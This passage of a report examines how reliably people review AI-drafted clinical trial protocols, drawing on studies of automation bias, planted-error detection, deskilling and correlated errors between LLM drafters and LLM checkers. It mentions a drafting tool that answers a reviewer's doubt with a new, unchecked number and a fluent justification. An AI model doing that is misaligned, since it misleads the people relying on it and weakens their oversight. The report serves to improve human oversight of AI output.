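Reviewers also need to ask whether a measurement reflects what it is used to represent. ACRP describes an algorithm that used past healthcare costs to predict who needed extra care. It recommended less care for Black patients than for white patients with similar health, because Black patients' lower access to care had kept their costs down. An eligibility rule requiring two gout attacks recorded by a clinic could have a similar effect, by excluding people who have attacks at home and can't easily see a doctor. A tool trained on old protocols could reproduce such a rule, and a reviewer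 who knew only the biology of gout might accept it.

To notice an omission like the one in the liver example, a reviewer has to know what the section should cover. A reasonable test of competence is whether she could have outlined the section before seeing the draft. If she couldn't, she is likely to consider only what the draft covers.

### AI training for signatories

There seems to be no recognised qualification in reviewing AI-drafted protocols. In its white paper, ACRP calls continuing education crucial and emphasises human oversight, but the paper contains no standard examination that a sponsor could give its signatories. Ordinary GCP training covers the duties of sponsors and investigators, but a person could complete it without ever checking an LLM's output for errors.

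The EU AI Act is more general. From February 2025, Article 4 required organisations that use AI to take measures to ensure that relevant staff had sufficient "AI literacy", taking account of their experience and how they use the system. It didn't require a particular course or exam. The Commission later proposed replacing this duty with one for governments to encourage AI literacy, so a sponsor should check the article as amended in July 2026 before relying on it.

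Proposed changes to EU trial law may introduce a more specific rule. The Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act (Regulation)* (2026) sets out the Commission's December 2025 proposal. A sponsor planning to use AI in a trial would have to assess the AI's benefits and risks for patient safety and reliable data, and describe its purpose and process in the protocol. EMA would develop guidelines with other bodies.

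The proposed article doesn't set a qualification for the person making the assessment. It is also unclear whether using AI to draft the protocol would count as using it in the trial. If it did, the signatory would approve a description of the tool along with the dose rule, and would need to understand both.

For now, sponsors have to design their own training. A general course on how LLMs work would help a little, but a pharmacologist would probably learn more by reviewing old dosing sections with known errors and then seeing which ones she missed. The results could go in her training record, and an inspector would learn much more from them than from a certificate of attendance.

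### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A competent reviewer may lose some of their skill if a tool does most of the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen.

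After the AI was introduced, doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

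This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, and the patients before and after may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. The centres were also busier. The study covered 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before without it. Since AI usually increases detection, something else had probably changed too.

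The study also tested a very different task from protocol review, since a doctor watching a moving image has seconds to notice a growth, while a pharmacologist can spend an afternoon on a dosing section. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill, and the study didn't show whether the doctors recovered once they worked without AI again. The study justifies checking whether protocol reviewers get worse, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

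Evidence on learning new skills is more directly relevant to junior staff. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had the assistant write the code, although they chose for themselves how to use it.

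The experiment was small, covered a single short task, and tested programming rather than pharmacology. But pharmacologists also learn partly by working through problems, such as how much of a drug will build up in someone whose kidneys remove it slowly. If a tool drafts every dosing section, a junior pharmacologist may read fifty kidney-function thresholds without having to work one out. She could meet any requirement for years of experience and still be unable to recognize a wrong threshold.

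## How reliably people catch errors in AI output

A pharmacologist who knows enough to recognise a wrong kidney threshold can still miss one. To protect participants, she has to notice the error, correct it properly, and refuse to sign if nobody will correct it. She could fail at any of these. A reviewer of the liver trial might notice that a 28-day period looks short and change it to 42 days, which is still less than the two months the inflammation takes to appear. Another might work out the right period but sign the old version because the first patient is due on Monday.

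### The missing experiment

Planting known errors in a few protocols before they are sent for approval would show how often signatories catch them. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published, whether or not the protocols were written with AI. Some sponsors may have run one privately, but they have little reason to publish results that might show their own executives missing errors.

The available evidence comes from people doing other jobs. This table starts with the jobs that most resemble approving a protocol:

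| Who took the test | What resembles protocol sign-off | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committees that received flawed protocols | The document is the same, and the committee can refuse it | The committee doesn't work for the sponsor |
| Journal reviewers who received trial reports with planted errors | The text is long and technical, and the errors concern trial methods | The trial is already over |
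| Doctors who checked AI-drafted messages and notes | A named person releases text that an AI drafted | The texts are short |
| Doctors who received faulty AI advice on a diagnosis | The AI gives a plausible wrong answer | Nobody approves a document |
| Radiologists who received faulty AI ratings of X-rays | An expert has to overrule a wrong suggestion | The task is mostly visual |

The order of the rows is debatable. Anyone who thinks fluent AI text is the main danger would put the experiments on doctors first, because nobody studied in the top two rows was checking an LLM's work.

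### Flawed protocols sent to ethics committees

The closest test was an undercover investigation by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*). Investigators invented a medical device company and a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence. They wrote a deliberately vague protocol for a device to help women heal after surgery. The device resembled the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the protocol to three commercial IRBs, chosen partly because they required less paperwork than others.

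One IRB approved the protocol unanimously after minor edits. According to its minutes, members thought the study was "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that FDA had cleared the device for sale. No member checked, although a search of FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

The other two boards did much better. One noticed that the protocol mentioned animal tests and asked for the results, which didn't exist. The other asked for the diagram where the surgeon would record his incisions. One of its members called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and the board voted unanimously to reject it.

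Three boards are far too few to give a detection rate, and catching a wholly fraudulent submission is a different problem from catching one wrong number in an honest protocol. The careful boards caught the fraud by asking for something that the protocol referred to but didn't contain. A signatory would have to do the same to discover that an LLM had cited an animal study that nobody ran.

In an older experiment with more boards, Goldman and Katz (1982) sent the same three protocols to 32 IRBs at major universities, and 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a substantial number of the boards approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they didn't consistently identify the same deficiencies. The chair of one board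 replied that judging the scientific design wasn't an IRB's job. The current GCP guideline expects committees to be able to judge a trial's science, so boards might do better at that today.

More recent observations suggest that committees still concentrate on consent. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 protocol reviews at 10 large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, but in half they didn't compare the trial's risks with its benefits. They did consider the science, and often asked for changes to the design. Still, every member can read and improve a consent form, which isn't true of a dose rule. The people approving a protocol at a sponsor may divide their attention similarly.

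Published trials give indirect evidence of the design flaws that get through review. *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* found at least one avoidable design flaw in 37 of 74 published trials. Reviewers' miss rate can't be calculated from this figure, because nobody knows how many other flaws they removed before those trials began. The figure also depends on what the researchers counted as avoidable.

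### Errors planted in trial reports

Journal reviewers read long accounts of other people's trials and judge whether the methods are sound, which is close to what a signatory does. In 1998, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

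In a larger repeat of the exercise, published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, or 29%. After the first paper, some reviewers received training, in person or from a self-study package. By the third paper the average had risen only to 3.0, and the training accounted for little of that increase.

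These rates probably understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the other errors. Journal reviewers also work unpaid, can't call the statistician, and know that nobody will take a drug because of their report. A pharmacologist checking one section with the study reports at hand should do better than 29%, though an executive who reads all 150 pages in an evening might not.

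More time would help reviewers catch errors, but they might need more than a sponsor could give. *Readers as research detectives* (2009) discusses a published trial that several systematic reviewers and participants in a course on evidence-based medicine had all rated highly. Karim Hirji then spent three months investigating it and found problems that might have invalidated its conclusions. Most of them wouldn't have shown up on a checklist.

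### Doctors checking AI drafts

People wrote the text in those studies. To test how doctors handle AI writing that they must approve, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelt a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked signs of a blood clot. The fourth misdiagnosed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

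*Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes a test in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained four errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught and corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without editing them. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and left the error in. If an audit trail shows that the pharmacologist made twelve changes to the dosing section, that is evidence that she read it, but she may have changed only the wording and missed an error in the dosing.

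The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so we don't know how many would have made the same mistakes unaided. Some might well have given the outdated vaccine advice from memory. But doctors could detect most of these errors using only the patient's message and ordinary medical knowledge, while detecting the error in the liver trial also requires a journal article and an enrolment spreadsheet.

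Studies of hospital notes show more mixed results. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 LLM-drafted discharge notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who edited that draft removed the error, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One error is too few to estimate a detection rate, and a doctor with the patient's record could easily have checked this one.

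The same audit found six omissions. When the six doctors wrote those notes by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item. The researchers concluded that the missing details probably weren't important. That may be right for a discharge note, but with protocols, people and LLMs trained on people's writing may overlook the same things, and a human check would do little to catch them.

Text edited from an AI draft can also contain more made-up content than text edited from a colleague's draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents edited summaries of patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by an LLM, and made over 20% fewer edits to the LLM's. Senior doctors then rated the two sets of edited summaries equal in overall quality. They found the LLM-based ones more complete, but also judged them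 to contain more made-up content, by about one point on a ten-point scale. Most of it was minor, such as awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

### What editing can add

The strongest case for human review comes from Kyoto. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned 21 doctors in a hospital eye department to write from scratch or to edit an LLM's drafts. Seventeen of them finished. Each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients, and eye specialists who didn't know which method had produced a document scored it from 0 to 10:

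| How the document was produced | Average score, summaries | Average score, referrals |
|---|---|---|
| LLM draft that a doctor edited | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Doctor alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| LLM draft without editing | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Doctors improved the LLM's drafts a good deal. The edited drafts were better than what doctors wrote alone, but in the main analysis that difference was statistically significant only for referrals. Editing didn't clearly save time. Doctors with the LLM took about a minute less per summary and almost a minute more per referral, and both differences could be due to chance.

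We can't tell from the trial how many errors the doctors caught, because the researchers planted none. Only one specialist scored each patient's documents, so nobody could check whether a second would have agreed. The specialists correctly identified 76% of the summaries that doctors had written alone, so they weren't entirely blind to the method. The hospital's eye department had also helped develop the tool. The LLM's task was to copy facts from a patient's record into a template, and the doctor could check the result against the record. That task is closer to moving approved protocol text into the M11 template than to proposing a dose.

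People are also good at correcting speech-recognition output. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But these errors are often easier to notice than an LLM's, because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, while an LLM's mistakes usually make sense. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to identify.

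These studies provide fairly good evidence that review removes errors a reader can check against a source at hand, but only weak evidence that it removes errors a reader would need outside information to spot. Those errors are the most likely to remain in a protocol.

### When the AI gives wrong advice

A reviewer who knows how LLMs fail might be less likely to accept their errors. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

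*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, compared doctors offered error-free ChatGPT advice with doctors offered advice that was faulty in three of six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the faulty advice did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three would have been about 28 points.

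The result is probably sound as far as it goes. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated three weeks before the trial began, and the doctors who marked the answers didn't know who had received which advice. But both groups had an AI, so the comparison is between good advice and partly bad advice. Some of the gap may reflect doctors missing out on help that the other group received. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so it shows that 20 hours of training didn't remove the problem but not whether it reduced it. (A follow-up trial in 2026 raised doctors' scores by 7.6 points with warning cues, as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports.)

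Another experiment, with 223 healthcare professionals, did compare bad advice with none. Wrong AI recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without any. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which describes the experiment, adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The pharmacologist can compare the doses in two sections of a protocol in a minute, but testing a 28-day observation period against outside evidence might take her a day. She is therefore more likely to accept the tool's number for the observation period, even though that is the number she most needs to question.

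Showing the AI's reasoning may not help much either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had received misleading LLM output often kept their answers or made them worse, and seeing the LLM's chain of reasoning didn't undo the effect. The study's estimates are so imprecise that only their direction is useful.

People don't always defer to AI, though. In a 2024 trial, 50 doctors diagnosed cases with or without an LLM. Those with the LLM scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. So the doctors who had the LLM must have ignored a lot of good advice, or never asked for it. A protocol reviewer can make the same mistake by dismissing a checking tool's correct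 finding, which leaves the error in the protocol.

### Experience and the mammography study

The best-known experiment on deference to AI predates its use for drafting documents. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer suspicion, with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

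| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. Their difference in skill appeared only when the AI was wrong, so a company that judged its reviewers by their ordinary results wouldn't have seen it. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was incorrect.

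These figures shouldn't be applied directly to protocols. Adjacent ratings can be hard to tell apart, and people are easier to sway on close judgements than on clear ones. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would also soon lose its users' trust. But the differences by experience are still worrying for sign-off, because an executive who approves the whole protocol is an inexperienced reader of almost every section.

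### Whether it helps to know that AI wrote the text

There is little evidence on whether a label such as "An LLM drafted this section" makes reviewers more sceptical. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five hospital doctors rate answers to difficult questions about their own patients. The doctors first questioned three LLMs themselves and rated 75 answers. They then sent new questions to the researchers and received four answers to each, three from LLMs and one written by a person, without knowing which was which.

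The median rating of the LLMs' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90), so knowing the source apparently didn't make the doctors rate the answers higher or lower. But in the first stage the doctors also chose the questions to put to the LLM and decided when to stop, so the labels were not the only difference between the stages. There were only five doctors, and real effects in opposite directions could have cancelled each other out.

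The same study also found that doctors' satisfaction with an answer didn't correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature it cited. The doctors were rating usefulness and hadn't been told to check the references, so this wasn't a test of error detection. But it suggests that a reviewer's good impression of a section is weak evidence that its sources support it. A sponsor that asks its reviewers "Are you happy with Section 6?" may be collecting only that impression.

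### Time pressure, fatigue and rare errors

Most of these experiments gave people a short task in a quiet room. Protocol reviewers often have a deadline and other work, and few studies have directly measured how those pressures affect the review of AI-written text. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (2026) raises the concern that reviewing large numbers of AI-written notes could tire doctors and lead to incomplete checks, but gives no data on this. Measurements of how workload and time pressure affect checking come mainly from radiology, where researchers can count missed findings.

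People seem to miss much more when they read quickly. In a 2015 pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists read some CT scans at their normal pace and others about twice as fast. They missed a major finding in 10% of scans at the normal pace and 27% at the faster one. The sample was tiny, but the direction of the effect is unsurprising.

However, time pressure may not make people defer to AI more often. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate in about 7% of cases. A time limit didn't raise that figure, although it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. Unlike reviewers of an AI draft, these experts had committed to their own estimate before they saw the AI's.

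The evidence that fatigue makes people less accurate is weaker than people often assume. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) tested 40 radiologists and trainees on finding fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, a small but real decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial covering about 1.2 million women in English breast screening, where two people read each mammogram. They had the second reader go through the batch in a different order, so that the two wouldn't be tired for the same patients, but this made no difference to the number of cancers found.

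People seem to miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. People who seldom find anything apparently stop searching sooner, or need stronger evidence before they decide they have found something.

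A good drafting tool could make protocol reviewers less careful. If a pharmacologist has checked forty AI-drafted thresholds and all were right, she will probably check the next one less closely. Biro and colleagues suspected that something similar happened in their experiment, since most of the drafts the doctors saw were fine.

A more accurate tool can leave fewer errors in a protocol even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose one tool gets 20 numbers wrong and reviewers miss 12% of them, which leaves between two and three errors on average. If a better tool gets two wrong and reviewers miss 30%, fewer than one remains on average. (The miss rates come from mammography and are only for illustration.) The danger is in assuming that reviewers will catch rare errors as reliably as they caught common ones, and in cutting review time because reviewers so seldom find anything.

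### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

An American insurance case shows how little review a required sign-off can involve. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether each claim was for a test or treatment that Cigna covered for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off on denials in batches without opening the patient's file.

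At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials come to 100 hours of work. Nobody can read a claim in 1.2 seconds, so in most cases the doctor probably didn't look at the individual claim.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, relies on simple code matching rather than AI, and takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care because of it. These are fair points, but patients may still receive unexpected bills.

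It would be an exaggeration to say that pharmaceutical executives sign protocols the way Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials, because most of the conditions that made that possible are different for protocols. A sponsor approves a handful of protocols a year, not thousands of claims a day, and several departments read each one. An insurer also saves money when its doctors agree with the software, whereas a sponsor loses a great deal if a bad protocol ruins its trial.

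The resemblance is closer for smaller decisions within the review. A checking tool may produce 200 findings on a long protocol, each for the reviewer to accept or dismiss. A reviewer who sees 180 trivial findings about abbreviations will be tempted to accept or dismiss the other 20 in bulk, and one of those might concern the dose. The record would then show a qualified person's decision on every finding, even though the reviewer hadn't considered each one.

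### Finding an error, fixing it and refusing to sign

Reviewers who notice a problem don't necessarily improve the document. A large study of American IRBs in the 1970s found that the boards required changes or more information in half of the projects they reviewed, most often about consent. Yet the modified consent forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals, according to the National Academies' summary.

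AI could make this better or worse. If the pharmacologist tells a drafting tool that the observation period looks too short, the tool will immediately produce a new number and a fluent justification. She may then feel she has dealt with the problem, even though she has only replaced one unchecked number with another.

Reviewers refuse protocols even less often. One teaching hospital's IRB considered 168 new protocols over a year in the early 1980s. It approved 28% without comment and 64% with comments, deferred about 8%, and rejected none. Of the 13 protocols it deferred, researchers resubmitted nine and dropped four. A board can therefore stop a trial without voting against it, so counting only formal rejections will understate how often reviewers withhold approval.

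Journal reviewers show more clearly that people can notice an error without rejecting the work. One of the errors in Schroter's test papers was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can invalidate a trial. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. A good number of reviewers therefore saw the flaw and didn't recommend rejecting the paper. Some may have thought that the authors could repair it, though that is hard to do once a trial has finished.

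Refusing to sign has consequences for the reviewer. In the 1970s study, researchers tended to take a less favourable view of IRBs that asked for more information or more changes. An IRB can tolerate that disapproval, but a pharmacologist who holds up her own employer's trial has to keep working with the people she has delayed. The experiments on error detection don't include comparable pressure, so even a perfect detection rate in them wouldn't show how often she would refuse to sign.

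### Whether a name makes the reviewer more careful

In Godlee's experiment, there was no sign that reviewers caught more errors when they signed their reports, although much of the faith in signatures rests on the idea that people take more care when their name is on the result. The researchers asked some reviewers to sign and others to stay anonymous. Those who signed commented on an average of 1.7 or 1.8 of the eight weaknesses, depending on whether they knew who had written the paper, while those who didn't sign commented on 1.9 to 2.1. The difference could easily be chance.

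In a related 1999 trial at the BMJ, van Rooyen and colleagues found that telling reviewers the authors would learn their names had no important effect on the quality of reviews, but made more people decline to review. This could benefit a sponsor if the people who decline know they aren't qualified, or be a nuisance if they are the people with the most to lose.

Auditors are a better comparison for protocol signers than journal reviewers, who risk only some embarrassment. An audit partner leads the check of a company's accounts and can face lawsuits and discipline if the audit was careless. Since 2008, British audit partners have had to sign the audit report in their own name as well as the firm's. Carcello and Li (2013) found that after the change, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings and auditors stated reservations in their reports more often. Audit fees also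 rose, possibly because partners did more work or charged more for the risk. The change coincided with the financial crisis, and although the study used comparison groups to allow for that, it's hard to be sure they were enough.

Studies elsewhere are less encouraging. Blay and colleagues (2014) found no improvement in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. In 2017, the United States adopted a milder rule requiring firms to name the partner in a public filing, and Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear effect on audit quality. Perhaps partners already knew the regulator could identify them, so publishing their names added little. A sponsor's signatory can also already be identified, since her name has always been on the protocol.

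Some organisations have tried moving the signature. A 2012 paper by Shu and colleagues claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top before they start, instead of at the bottom when they finish. Part of the evidence was an experiment in which customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. In 2020, the original authors and others found no effect in six new experiments with over 5,000 participants. The next year, the researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the paper. Even if the finding had been true, it concerned honesty about facts that people already knew, so it wouldn't have shown that signing first helps a pharmacologist notice a wrong observation period.

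How well people catch errors seems to depend more on what they have to answer for than on where they sign. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong advice or failed to flag a problem. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors in both situations than students who didn't have to justify anything. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, didn't have that effect. In an earlier study by the same group, professional pilots did no better when the researchers told them they would have to explain their performance, but pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, made fewer errors.

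These were small laboratory studies of cockpit displays, and a student who must face an experimenter in ten minutes is in a very different position from an executive who may face a court in six years. Still, they suggest that if someone's bonus depends on the trial starting in March, signing for "approval" could make her more careful about meeting that date. The pharmacologist has a better reason to compare the 28 days with the two months if she knows a colleague will ask her on Thursday how she did it.

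## How to organise the review behind the signature

The colleague who asks the pharmacologist on Thursday how she made the comparison is acting as a second reviewer. How much he adds depends on how well he spots errors and whether he tends to miss the same ones she does.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a draft contains 10 errors and each of two reviewers misses 40% of them. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones for protocols. One reviewer alone would leave four errors. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, both miss 16% of the errors (40% of 40%), which leaves 1.6 on average. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 errors remain, so the second reviewer catches 1.2 errors that the first missed, instead of 2.4.

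The share of errors that both reviewers miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares each reviewer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. In the example, the total is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. If ρ were 1, the second reviewer would find nothing new.

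Two reviewers who work independently can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. If neither of two pharmacologists has read the article about the related drug, both will probably accept the 28-day observation period in the liver trial. Having them work separately wouldn't prevent this, but giving one of them the article might.

### Why a similar AI makes a poor second reviewer

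If an LLM wrote the draft, a checker built on a similar model has learned from much of the same text, so it will often accept the wrong numbers that the LLM wrote. The formula covers this case if we count the LLM as the first reviewer and each error it leaves in the draft as a miss. With the same rates and a correlation of 0.5, the checker would miss 70% of the errors in the draft (0.28 ÷ 0.4), although it misses only 40% of errors in general.

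*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself.

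Buying the checker from another company may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLMs judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Ten smaller judges had a correlation of only 0.21, but together they still provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between LLMs and a different type of AI judge.

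Choosing the better response is much easier to score than reviewing a protocol, so 0.56 is at best a rough guide. But a correlation of about 0.5 is plausible, and it changes which reviewer a company should want. Suppose a draft has ten errors and an AI checker that misses 40% of errors has already read it. Adding a better AI that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first AI's, leaves about 1.8 errors on average. Adding a person who misses 40%, independently of the AI, leaves 1.6.

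Models need to be accurate as well as different from one another. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by adding five weaker models to six leading ones, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% alone. An AI checker is still worth running, especially to find contradictions within the document, but it shouldn't count as the second reviewer of a dose rule that an AI proposed.

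### How long the reading takes

At three minutes a page, a 120-page protocol takes six hours to read. If it contains 60 numbers taken from other documents, and finding and judging each source takes ten minutes, the checks add ten hours. The whole review then takes one person two full working days.

If five specialists each read the whole protocol, they spend 30 hours on reading alone, much of it on pages they can't usefully judge. It seems better for one person to read everything and for specialists to read their own sections closely, along with whatever those sections depend on.

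### A review in seven steps

The table sets out one way to organise this.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record what AI produced | Drafts, prompts and model versions | A list of the passages and numbers that AI proposed | A writer rewords the sentence and removes the label, but the number is still the AI's |
| 2. Link claims to sources | The list and the study reports | A link from each number to a particular page | The page is genuine but concerns another drug |
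| 3. Judge critical choices first | The evidence, without the AI's proposal | The expert's dated answer, with reasons | The expert has already seen the draft |
| 4. Review each section | The draft, its sources and set questions | Corrections and written answers | Nobody takes on a question that crosses sections |
| 5. Reconcile | The expert's answers, the draft and the corrections | A decision and a reason for each difference | People split the difference or defer to the most senior person |
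| 6. Attest | Reviewed sections and a list of open questions | Signatures or a refusal | The approver sees only that every step is marked complete |
| 7. Re-review amendments | A full comparison of the texts, and any facts that have changed | New signatures for the affected sections | Reviewers look only at the altered words |

No trial appears to have tested the whole sequence on protocols. The supporting evidence covers only some of its parts, and nearly all of it comes from other kinds of work.

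### Keeping a record of what AI produced

A reviewer needs to know which decisions came from an AI tool, and an investigator may need to know this years later. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a time-stamped log that would reveal any tampering. The log would hold the model version, prompts and settings, as well as the approvals, waivers and attestations that companies often leave scattered across emails and separate systems. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, patients' follow-up is delayed after a health system starts using an LLM to draft notes. Investigators need to find out which version was running and how often doctors accepted its suggestions almost unchanged.

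For the liver trial, a useful entry might be: "Section 6, 28 days. Proposed by the drafting tool on 3 March from two chemotherapy protocols. Pharmacologist's own answer: 60 days. Changed on 5 March because of the article on the related drug." The full log could run to thousands of lines, so reviewers would need a short list of decisions drawn from it. The design is sensible, but although Ojewale and colleagues have built software for it, they have not tested whether it reduces errors.

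The blog Healthcare Law Insights warns that an LLM may propose different eligibility criteria from the same prompt on different days, so a sponsor may be unable to reproduce them for an inspector. The sponsor should therefore save the output itself. An inspector needs to know why someone accepted the criteria more than they need to see them reproduced, because a human pharmacologist might also choose a different threshold if she started again next year.

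### Linking claims to sources

Links to source passages save a reviewer from having to search for them. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) reports the closest test of this on protocols. The tool it tested extracts facts from a protocol and keeps references to the passages it used. Thirteen clinical research coordinators, who run trials day to day, each filled in one spreadsheet from a protocol by hand and corrected another that the tool had filled in. The median time was 150 minutes by hand and 90 minutes with the tool, and the corrected spreadsheets scored higher overall.

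The paper also gives scores for the same version of the tool without any human correction. These are the scores out of 100:

| Information extracted | Coordinator alone | Tool alone | Tool, then coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect definitions and reporting | 46 | 78 | 76 |
| General information | 74 | 76 | 80 |
| Eligibility criteria | 97 | 78 | 94 |
| Treatments | 56 | 69 | 67 |
| Site requirements | 49 | 46 | 50 |
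| Schedule of visits | 66 | 71 | 69 |

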